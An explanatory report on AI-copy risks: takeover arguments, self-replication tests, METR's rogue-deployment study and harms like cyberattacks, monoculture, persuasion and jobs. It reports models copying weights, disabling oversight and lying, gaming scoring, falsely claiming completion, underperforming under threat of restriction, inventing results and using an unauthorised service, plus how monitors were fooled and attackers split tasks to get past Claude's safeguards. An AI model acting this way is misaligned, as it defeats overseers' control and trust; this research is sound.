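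The scenario could also start with a single copy, with the large population coming later. If people kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's chips, one system that escaped would have plenty of computing power available and little competition for it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed the argument with Karnofsky, described this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### Objections and replies

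Karnofsky agreed that people's ability to switch off servers would make an AI takeover harder, but he expected a large population of AI systems to find some way around this, especially if the AI systems that people used for defence were on the same side. His reply assumes that the systems can prepare for some time without anyone noticing. METR tested that assumption inside AI companies in 2026.

Another objection is that several companies and governments will have advanced AI, so their systems might hold each other in check. Karnofsky thought this would work only while each system fought for its owner. If the systems sided with each other, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AI relative to that of humanity, however many owners there were.

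Both replies depend on coordination between the systems, which Karnofsky assumed without explaining in detail. A reader asked why the systems would cooperate at all. The reader suggested that if they pursue their goals to extremes, even a small difference between two systems' goals might break up an alliance, and the competition could give people time to react. Karnofsky answered that this was unclear, but he thought it at least reasonably likely that systems built by very similar methods would share many goals, or would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

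The case for coordination is strongest for copies of a single model. They have the same weights, so they tend to respond alike, and each copy's behavior is good evidence of what the others will do. But each copy also acts on its own task and context. If a buyer and a seller both send copies of the same model to negotiate, the two copies work against each other. The case is weaker for models from different developers, which don't share weights. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on collusion between agents as limited. The first large real-world case came that July, with the attack on Hugging Face.

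Warning signs of an AI takeover might not give people enough time to act. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but he pointed out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader replied that a revolution divides a society, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would have good reason to unite, though the reader conceded that humanity has a mixed record of uniting against global problems. OpenAI's pauses of 11 days and two weeks in 2026 fit both views, since the company responded to warnings and then carried on.

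Karnofsky also answered the objection that AI systems have no bodies. He wrote that they could recruit people and operate robots and military equipment remotely.

A critic, a self-described non-specialist, tried to turn Karnofsky's argument into a detailed scenario for 2036 and thought the claim of hundreds of millions of copies needed more support. At 2021 prices of about $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP, Karnofsky's assumed training run would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly economic output. If prices halve every two and a half to four years, it would cost about $160 billion to $740 billion in 2036. The critic concluded that a government would probably pay for and direct such a project.

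He also doubted that anyone could put so many copies to work in the six months to two years before rivals caught up. A manager suddenly given a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, build a hierarchy and keep people from undoing each other's work. New products need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, which take time however many researchers there are. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents on one platform suggest that companies can organise tens of thousands of copies, still far below Karnofsky's figure.

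The critic's political point works in the other direction. If rival states believe that the first to build human-level AI will dominate the rest, each has a reason to steal or sabotage the others' work and to hurry its own, and the state in second place has the least time for safety. Each would also want to protect its research in fortified sites with their own power supply and isolated staff. Such a site would closely resemble the secure base in Karnofsky's fourth premise, except that people would have built it on purpose. The critic still found a takeover plausible and did not think it required hundreds of millions of copies.

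### Four routes to losing control

Karnofsky's scenario combines developments that can also happen separately. The table lists four routes, only one of which needs many copies from the start.

| Route | What has to happen | Copies needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication on outside computers | a system obtains its own weights, finds computing power and money, and keeps running | one |
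| Rogue deployment inside the developer | an agent runs copies on the company's own chips without approval, and nobody notices | one |
| Open-weight model | the developer publishes the weights, and someone runs the model without safeguards or lets it act unsupervised | one |
| Gradual handover | companies and governments leave so many decisions to AI systems that people can no longer steer the whole | very many, all running with permission |

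### Self-replication on outside computers

In 2024 METR analysed on paper whether agents could spread in this way. It found no decisive barrier to capable agents earning money, obtaining chips and staying hidden. Agents could pay for the chips through fraud, and the authorities would have trouble finding a network spread over many small sites.

Other safety researchers have debated how much this would matter. One argued only that rogue systems of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried. He accepted that they would probably need further abilities or far more resources to take over or do great damage, and that their position would worsen as people took more care over who received new chips.

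An opponent thought crime would be hard to prevent but payments for computing power would be fairly easy to block. The defender doubted that blocking payments would be easy, because the authorities would have to control the sale and rental of ordinary servers with eight H100 chips. It is also unclear how useful one such server would be, since its chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least two servers.

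The most detailed public test of the necessary skills is *RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from a failure to its causes. It identified four things a system would have to do: obtain its own weights, get copies running on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access while avoiding recapture. It then divided these into 20 families of tasks. The institute gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The tests ran in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

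UK AISI tested seven leading models in this way. They did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing and renting a suitable server, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a bank-style identity check, and they struggled to get past realistic security protecting model weights or to set up copies that would last. The institute expected later models to find the identity check much easier, because image generation had improved since the test.

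The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were included. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of solving the task by that standard.

Ten copies that each try once have the same chance of at least one success as one copy that tries ten times, so having many copies helps when failed attempts have no consequences. It helps less when the copies fail for the same reason, which is likely if they share weights, or when failed attempts alert a bank or a server company.

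The institute has since reported that success on such component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. This doesn't mean that a model can replicate itself 60% of the time. If a system succeeded 60% of the time at each of the four things it must do, and any failure ended the attempt, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. A real attempt would contain many more than four steps. The average can also include a step that the system always fails, in which case it could never complete the sequence.

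According to UK AISI, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but success at every task wouldn't prove that it can. The first inference depends on the fault tree being complete. A human accomplice could pass the identity check for a system, and a model with published weights doesn't need to extract them.

A low score in these tests can reflect unwillingness instead of inability. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after recognising that the environment was simulated. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem in other tests, where models scored lower than usual after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use.

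They also report a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to a new server when it had the opportunity. The researchers had told the model that the weights were its own. In related experiments, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. These results show that a model can take such steps when researchers make them possible. They provide little evidence about whether it could find computing power, pay for it and stay hidden. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the gap between such demonstrations and lasting independence to be large.

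### A rogue deployment inside the developer

A system that starts a rogue deployment inside its developer faces fewer obstacles. It already runs on the company's network, next to more computing power than almost any outsider could buy, and it doesn't have to earn money or pass an identity check.

*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" and proposed sorting possible catastrophes by whether they involve one. The distinction is useful because a company's monitoring and usage limits apply only to the copies it knows about. The company therefore needs to argue separately that its approved copies can't cause a catastrophe under those safeguards and that no copies run outside them. A disloyal employee or a hacker could also start a rogue deployment, with or without the AI system's help.

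METR carried out the first systematic study of this route in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It ran six benchmarks, set eight open-ended challenges and collected reports of real incidents. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

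The agents' abilities were uneven. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. METR found the same agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills most needed to keep a deployment hidden.

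In *Landmark new METR report*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) describes several of the tests behind this finding. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. In another, a METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did hardly better than chance at telling them apart. METR also saw agents make obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent justifications.

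The evidence on motive came from agents working on hard tasks. Wiblin recounts a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with the help of an older model, but the account it was given had run out of credit. It noted that only the result was scored, searched the internet for a free AI service and used that instead. On one very hard programming task, the same model tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. Rates this high occur mainly when a task is extremely difficult or impossible.

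The motive METR considers plausible is that extra computing power would help an agent finish such a task, or appear to finish it. Wiblin describes the motive more broadly, as models pursuing goals of their own. METR's evidence supports the narrower reading, because outside artificial scenarios METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A copy that an agent starts in order to finish one task is still a rogue deployment, but it has no obvious reason to keep running afterwards, whereas Karnofsky's scenario requires systems that wait for years and pursue a shared goal.

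To test Anthropic's safeguards, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside the company playing a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR points out that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. Current models work through hard problems in written text that a monitor can read, so they can't plan in private as a human intruder can. Anthropic repaired faults as he found them. Rein estimated that the company would catch a hostile model within a few days, or weeks at most, and could then undo most of its work.

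METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The opening that Rein found was enough for about one copy of an existing leading model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a system that tried to take the weights would also have needed two people's approval to access them.

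METR did not observe an actual rogue deployment of this kind, and it placed a researcher inside only one company. It found that agents couldn't survive an active search, but that is reassuring only if someone investigates, and the finding does not show how long a single extra copy might run before anyone did. A company that runs 30,000 agents at once gives rare behaviour 30,000 chances to appear, and it could easily overlook one more copy among them.

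The protection from readable reasoning may not last either. METR attributed this protection partly to the design of the models, which at that time could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A developer that changed this design would lose much of the benefit. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It plans to repeat the exercise, and argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more useful for this risk than a single assessment when a model is released.

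### Open-weight models that nobody can recall

A developer who publishes a system's weights loses control of it even if the system never escapes. Bengio and colleagues explain that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which deters many casual users. A determined user can still find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so a fault in the original remains in every product that still uses it.

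Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further on harmful examples. Developers have tried to make this harder. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can work ten times better than adding defences afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. Before releasing open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI tested them by retraining them for harmful purposes, and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability.

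Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can usually switch it off, so publishing weights is not the same as losing control in the strict sense. Control is lost when that person cannot stop the system or chooses not to. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might direct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice, because they think less human control would be desirable, or because they have become emotionally attached to the system. A company can refuse to serve such people, but if the weights are public, one willing user among millions is enough for control to be lost.

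Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed models by less than a year, which may be the most important fact about open-weight models for tests of self-replication. If that continues, any ability that tests find in a closed model will be available to everyone within about a year, without the monitoring that METR studied. A safety argument that relies on the model not yet having an ability will therefore hold only for a short time.

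The usual way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This keeps regulators from blaming a new model for abilities that people already have. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small, acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in total risk.

Theft would similarly make a closed model's weights available, and the thief would face none of the commercial or legal pressure that restrains a company. As of December 2025, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading company's weights, although research suggests that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

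There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars can study and test the model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and small language communities can adapt the model to their needs. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk, but a developer has to make this judgement before release and can't reverse it.

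### Gradual handover of decisions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slower loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, but many things people care about are hard to measure. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes while actual crime stays the same. As more institutions work this way, the measured results keep improving and fewer people understand what produces them.

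Christiano added a second part with a more sudden ending. Training might accidentally favour systems that seek influence, because a system that wants to keep its position has a reason to score well. Such systems would behave well in normal times. But during a war or a natural disaster, some could fail when people could not easily replace them, and the failures could spread faster than anyone could repair them. This part resembles Karnofsky's scenario and depends on many automated systems failing together.

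Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that largely cooperates, so both have a reason to take people's interests into account. That reason would weaken if AI systems did most of the work, much as a government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to its taxpayers. The changes would also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer needed human workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

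This route requires very large numbers of copies, and it is possible even if every copy does what its user asked. Switching off one system achieves little when thousands of companies depend on similar ones, and a company that gave up its AI systems while others kept theirs would lose business to them.

People would still own the companies and have the vote, but their ability to change course would depend on whether they could still judge the advice they received and withstand the consequences of rejecting it. No experiment like RepliBench can settle this, because there is no single moment at which a system passes or fails. Researchers would have to track slow changes, such as how often officials overrule AI recommendations and whether an institution could still work for a week without the system. The argument's account of incentives is plausible, but there is much less evidence for the final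 outcome it predicts than for METR's claims about present agents.

### How the deployment environment changes the risk

The same model can be nearly harmless in one environment and dangerous in another, depending on what Bengio and colleagues call criticality, access and permissions. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms are examples of critical systems. An agent's permissions may include running code, spending money, opening accounts and communicating with other systems.

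If a customer service chatbot and an agent that manages a company's cloud servers run on the same weights, a test of the model alone would give the same result for both. The chatbot can give a customer bad advice, but it has no way to start another copy of itself. The agent can create new computing resources as part of its ordinary work, so it already meets one of the four requirements for self-replication.

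A leading AI developer's own offices are an extreme environment by all three measures. The agents there work on AI research, run next to some of the largest computing clusters in the world, and often have broad permissions. Wiblin notes that most people who use agents at technology companies let them act with the employee's own permissions and without asking for approval each time, because constant requests would slow the work. These conditions help explain why METR found a rogue deployment plausible in these companies while models still had trouble establishing themselves on outside computers.

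A deployer can reduce these risks without changing the model. The bank in the earlier example could give its coding agent a copy of the payment program to work on and have an employee install the finished version. The agent would then have no permission to alter the live system, whatever tendencies it acquired in training, but every change would take longer. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to work against such limits, because safeguards take time and money and companies believe that adopting AI early brings a lasting advantage.

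If a thousand copies of an AI system can exchange messages, all of them can use a weakness that one finds, whereas isolated copies must each find it alone. Keeping copies apart is therefore one of the few safeguards that become more valuable as the number of copies grows, but it works only if it actually prevents them from communicating.

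## Direct harm to society from deployed systems, 2025 and 2026

Isolating copies and limiting their permissions do little to prevent harm when a user wants the system to do damage, when the system is wrong, or when it works well and millions of people use it at once. These are cases of direct harm rather than loss of control because someone can still switch the system off. Extra copies let an attacker make more attempts, make rare faults occur more often, and extend small effects on individuals to a whole population.

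Much of the evidence comes from tests and calculations. A test in which a model breaks into a simulated network measures what the model is able to do. Any estimate of the damage it would do to real networks is a projection, which also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. It calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

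The attackers wrote software that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or sorting stolen files, and handed them to separate Claude sessions. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the wider purpose was not visible within any one session. Using many copies therefore helped the attackers to get past Claude's safety training and to work faster.

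Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude exploited a weakness, used stolen passwords to go further into a network, or took data out. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person who only reviewed results could keep 6 to 120 intrusions going at once. The group mostly used standard open-source hacking tools, so it mainly gained labour from Claude.

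The true number per operator was probably lower, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The account also calls for caution because it comes from a single company, which recommends its own product for defence. Anthropic named no victims, gave no evidence for the link to China, and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for. It inferred the AI's share of the work from the pace and pattern of requests but did not explain how it counted. It also described the attack as "largely executed without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with the human approvals it lists. If the account is broadly right, the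 attack still counts as measured harm, because real organisations lost data.

Customers other than GTG-1002 have also misused AI systems. A public catalogue of malware research lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, though this count does not measure damage. In these cases people set out to misuse the system, which is a separate problem from agents attacking systems without being asked to.

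### What repeated attempts are worth

An attacker with many copies can also try the same target repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often a single attempt succeeds on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to complete takeover, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

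If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), and seven give 92%. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested later, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. At that rate, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

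Ten attempts are a small sample, so a model that succeeds in 3 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would then be between 29% and 99%.

A larger problem is that all ten attempts took place on the same network. Suppose that the model can always find a weakness in 30% of real networks and can never find one in the other 70%. On a network picked at random, one attempt would have a 30% chance of success, and five attempts would have the same chance of at least one success, because every copy would fail on the same networks. Real attempts probably fall between this case and full independence, since copies share blind spots but act somewhat differently because a model usually chooses each token with some randomness. An attacker can add variety by giving the copies different instructions or by using models from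 several developers.

The calculation also leaves out defenders. The institute's network had none, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. If each failed attempt had an even chance of leading a defender to close the gap, the chance that at least one of five consecutive attempts succeeded would be 46% instead of 83%. Five copies working at once might finish before anyone reacted, but they would also be easier to notice. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

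An attacker can also let each copy run longer. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost $1,000 at GPT-5's 2025 price for output tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with extra computing can therefore run more attempts or longer ones, and longer ones may work better when the copies keep failing at the same early step.

### A biology trial in which extra help made little difference

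A copy of an AI system can hack and check the result entirely on a computer, but it can't do laboratory work that way. The best evidence about laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that tested whether language models help beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus.

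The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

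The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also tended to get further in the tasks they did not finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

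Only nine people in the trial succeeded, too few to show much about the size of the effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

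Participants in the trial could use several models at the same time, but those who used them more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. Running more copies of a model would give a beginner more written explanations, but these help little if the beginner can't tell healthy cells from dying ones by eye, and the copies can't do the physical lab work.

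This limit may not last, because models have improved since the summer of 2025. A skilled user could also get more out of them than a beginner can. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A catastrophic AI-assisted biological attack remains a projection, and the trial somewhat lowers the estimated likelihood of one by beginners using models of that period.

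### When a rare fault repeats

A system can also cause harm that nobody intends. If it fails badly in one task out of a million and people give it a billion tasks a day, it will fail badly about 1,000 times a day. That volume is realistic, since ChatGPT alone was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day in late 2025.

If the failures are independent, they would occur at a steady rate of about 42 an hour. The daily total would nearly always be between about 900 and 1,100, so the operator could hire enough people to handle them.

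Now suppose the fault has a single trigger, such as an unusual date or a change in some widely used software. The trigger occurs one day in 1,000, and on that day it affects one task in 1,000. The long-run average is still 1,000 failures a day, but the system runs without a failure for 999 days and then fails a million times in one day. A team that can repair 1,000 cases a day would need almost three years to catch up.

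When failures are independent, users soon report a few cases and the developer can look for the cause while the damage is small, but failures that share a trigger provide no early cases to learn from. Banks and hospitals also plan for failures by assuming that other institutions will keep working, which is wrong if they all depend on the same model.

Shared weights make faults easier to correct. A developer who hosts the model can fix a fault once, and every new session then runs the corrected version, whereas different systems would each need their own repair. However, a bad correction also reaches every new session just as quickly.

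### How closely copies fail together

In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions make decisions with the same algorithm. They showed that a shared algorithm can be the best choice for each institution and still leave society worse off than if each had used its own, less accurate judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their concern that when every institution uses the same model, the errors become perfectly correlated and having many decision-makers no longer gives any protection.

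In a hypothetical case, five employers each use a screening system that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the systems make their mistakes independently, only one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If the employers use the same model with the same instructions, and so make the same mistakes, one in ten is. No employer would see a difference, because each still rejects one good applicant in ten. The harm falls on the applicants whom all five reject, and only someone who compares the five employers' decisions can see it.

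A shared model can help some applicants too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Peng and Garg on markets in which applicants and institutions choose each other. They found that monoculture can help applicants identify places that will take them, but makes the outcome more uncertain for those already at high risk. According to the same paper, many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. For those tasks, institutions could use different models without losing accuracy.

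Copies of the same language model often make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this overlap among agents that bet on the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. For agents running the same model, the average correlation between errors was 0.68, where 0 means that one agent's errors give no information about another's and 1 means that the agents always make the same errors. The correlation was highest for models from the French company Mistral, at 0.83, and lower for Meta's Llama, at 0.59.

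A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that n copies are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As the number of copies grows, this value approaches 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5, so a million copies would be hardly better than ten. In the experiment, a market of ten honest copies got 67.6% of the answers right, while a single copy got 70.2%. The margin of error is too wide to conclude that the market did worse, but it gained little from its size.

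This correlation makes copies less useful for checking each other. If the bank from the earlier example had ten copies of its coding agent review every change to the payment program, it would pay for ten reviewers and get little more benefit than from one. The correlation hinders an attacker less, because an attacker needs only one success and can check for it, whereas the bank needs the reviewers to agree on the right answer.

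Part of the correlation comes from the questions rather than from shared weights. Some questions are hard for everyone, so even unrelated forecasters tend to miss the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimated monoculture can almost disappear depending on how analysts define independence and which models and questions they include. This is a serious objection to claims that models agree "too much". It matters less to the bank, whose ten copies miss the same faults whatever the reason. It is relevant, though, if the bank is deciding whether to buy a second model, because a different model may miss the hard cases too.

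Monoculture can also affect what the copies produce. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models write less varied book reviews and code than their training data contains, and that changing the settings or the instructions did little to help. If programmers at many companies accept similar code from the same assistant, their software may have similar security holes, and an attacker who finds one could exploit it at all of those companies. The similarity of the code has been measured, but such an attack is still a projection, as is most of the harm that people fear from monoculture in language models.

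### Persuasion in large numbers

A system can also change society without any error or attack. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that AI could become a strong persuader partly because it never tires, costs little per conversation and can draft many replies before choosing the best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against skilled persuaders.

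In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Members of the public who acted as persuaders could earn a bonus of only £10, while the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

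| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The last lead in the table comes from the coaching experiment alone. Measured in the same way, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

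The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

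In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

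Running many copies of a model increases the number of conversations it can hold. The canvassers in the study had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. One percent of the roughly 2.2 million copies that OpenAI was running at an average moment in late 2025 could have held 22,000 at once, more than twice one canvasser's career total. The limit would be the number of people willing to take part. If 1% of an electorate had such a conversation, average agreement across the whole electorate would rise by 0.13 points at first and by 0.02 points some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

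Rival campaigns could also use the same models, and their efforts might partly cancel out. The researchers argue that influence could then pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will defend. This concern also applies to ordinary use, because a slight political slant in one model would reach all its users, while the different biases of a million human advisers might cancel out.

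The experiments measured the ability to persuade, and the money went to a children's charity. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, but there is no comparable measurement of how much these conversations have changed an election or public opinion. The worry about accuracy is better supported, because a campaign that persuades through the number of claims it makes has little reason to check them.

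### Young workers' jobs

AI's effect on employment also depends on scale. One company that uses an agent instead of hiring a graduate does not harm society, but if thousands of companies do so in the same year, a whole age group may struggle to start a career. Economists have better data on this than on persuasion, but they disagree about what the data mean.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it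 had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of young workers declined mostly because companies hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was steady or rising in occupations where people use it mainly as an aid.

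Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would equal only about 1.2% of the jobs in the sample.

Young people's employment fell 18 points further in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but the researchers do not claim that AI caused the difference. When they allowed for how many workers in each occupation have a degree, the difference shrank to 9 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting jobs for graduates, or, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, that adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect.

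The main rival explanation is remote work. Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by watching them, and both are harder when everyone works from home (The Irish Times, 2026). The jobs most exposed to AI can often be done from home too, so a study that looks only at AI may count the effects of remote work as effects of AI.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to separate the effects of AI and remote work. Entry-level hiring had fallen by 14% to 29%, depending on the country, while senior hiring had risen by 5% to 21%, according to Fortune (2026). AI exposure and remote work each predicted the decline when analysed separately. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank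 sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Other findings support the same conclusion. The Temple University economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026). The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI.

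Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections. They accept that exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. But by November 2022 those occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position, and they have since fallen below it. A general slowdown in hiring could also affect young people in exposed occupations most, because more of them start work only at 22 or later. But the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, two groups in which starting ages differ less between exposed and less exposed jobs.

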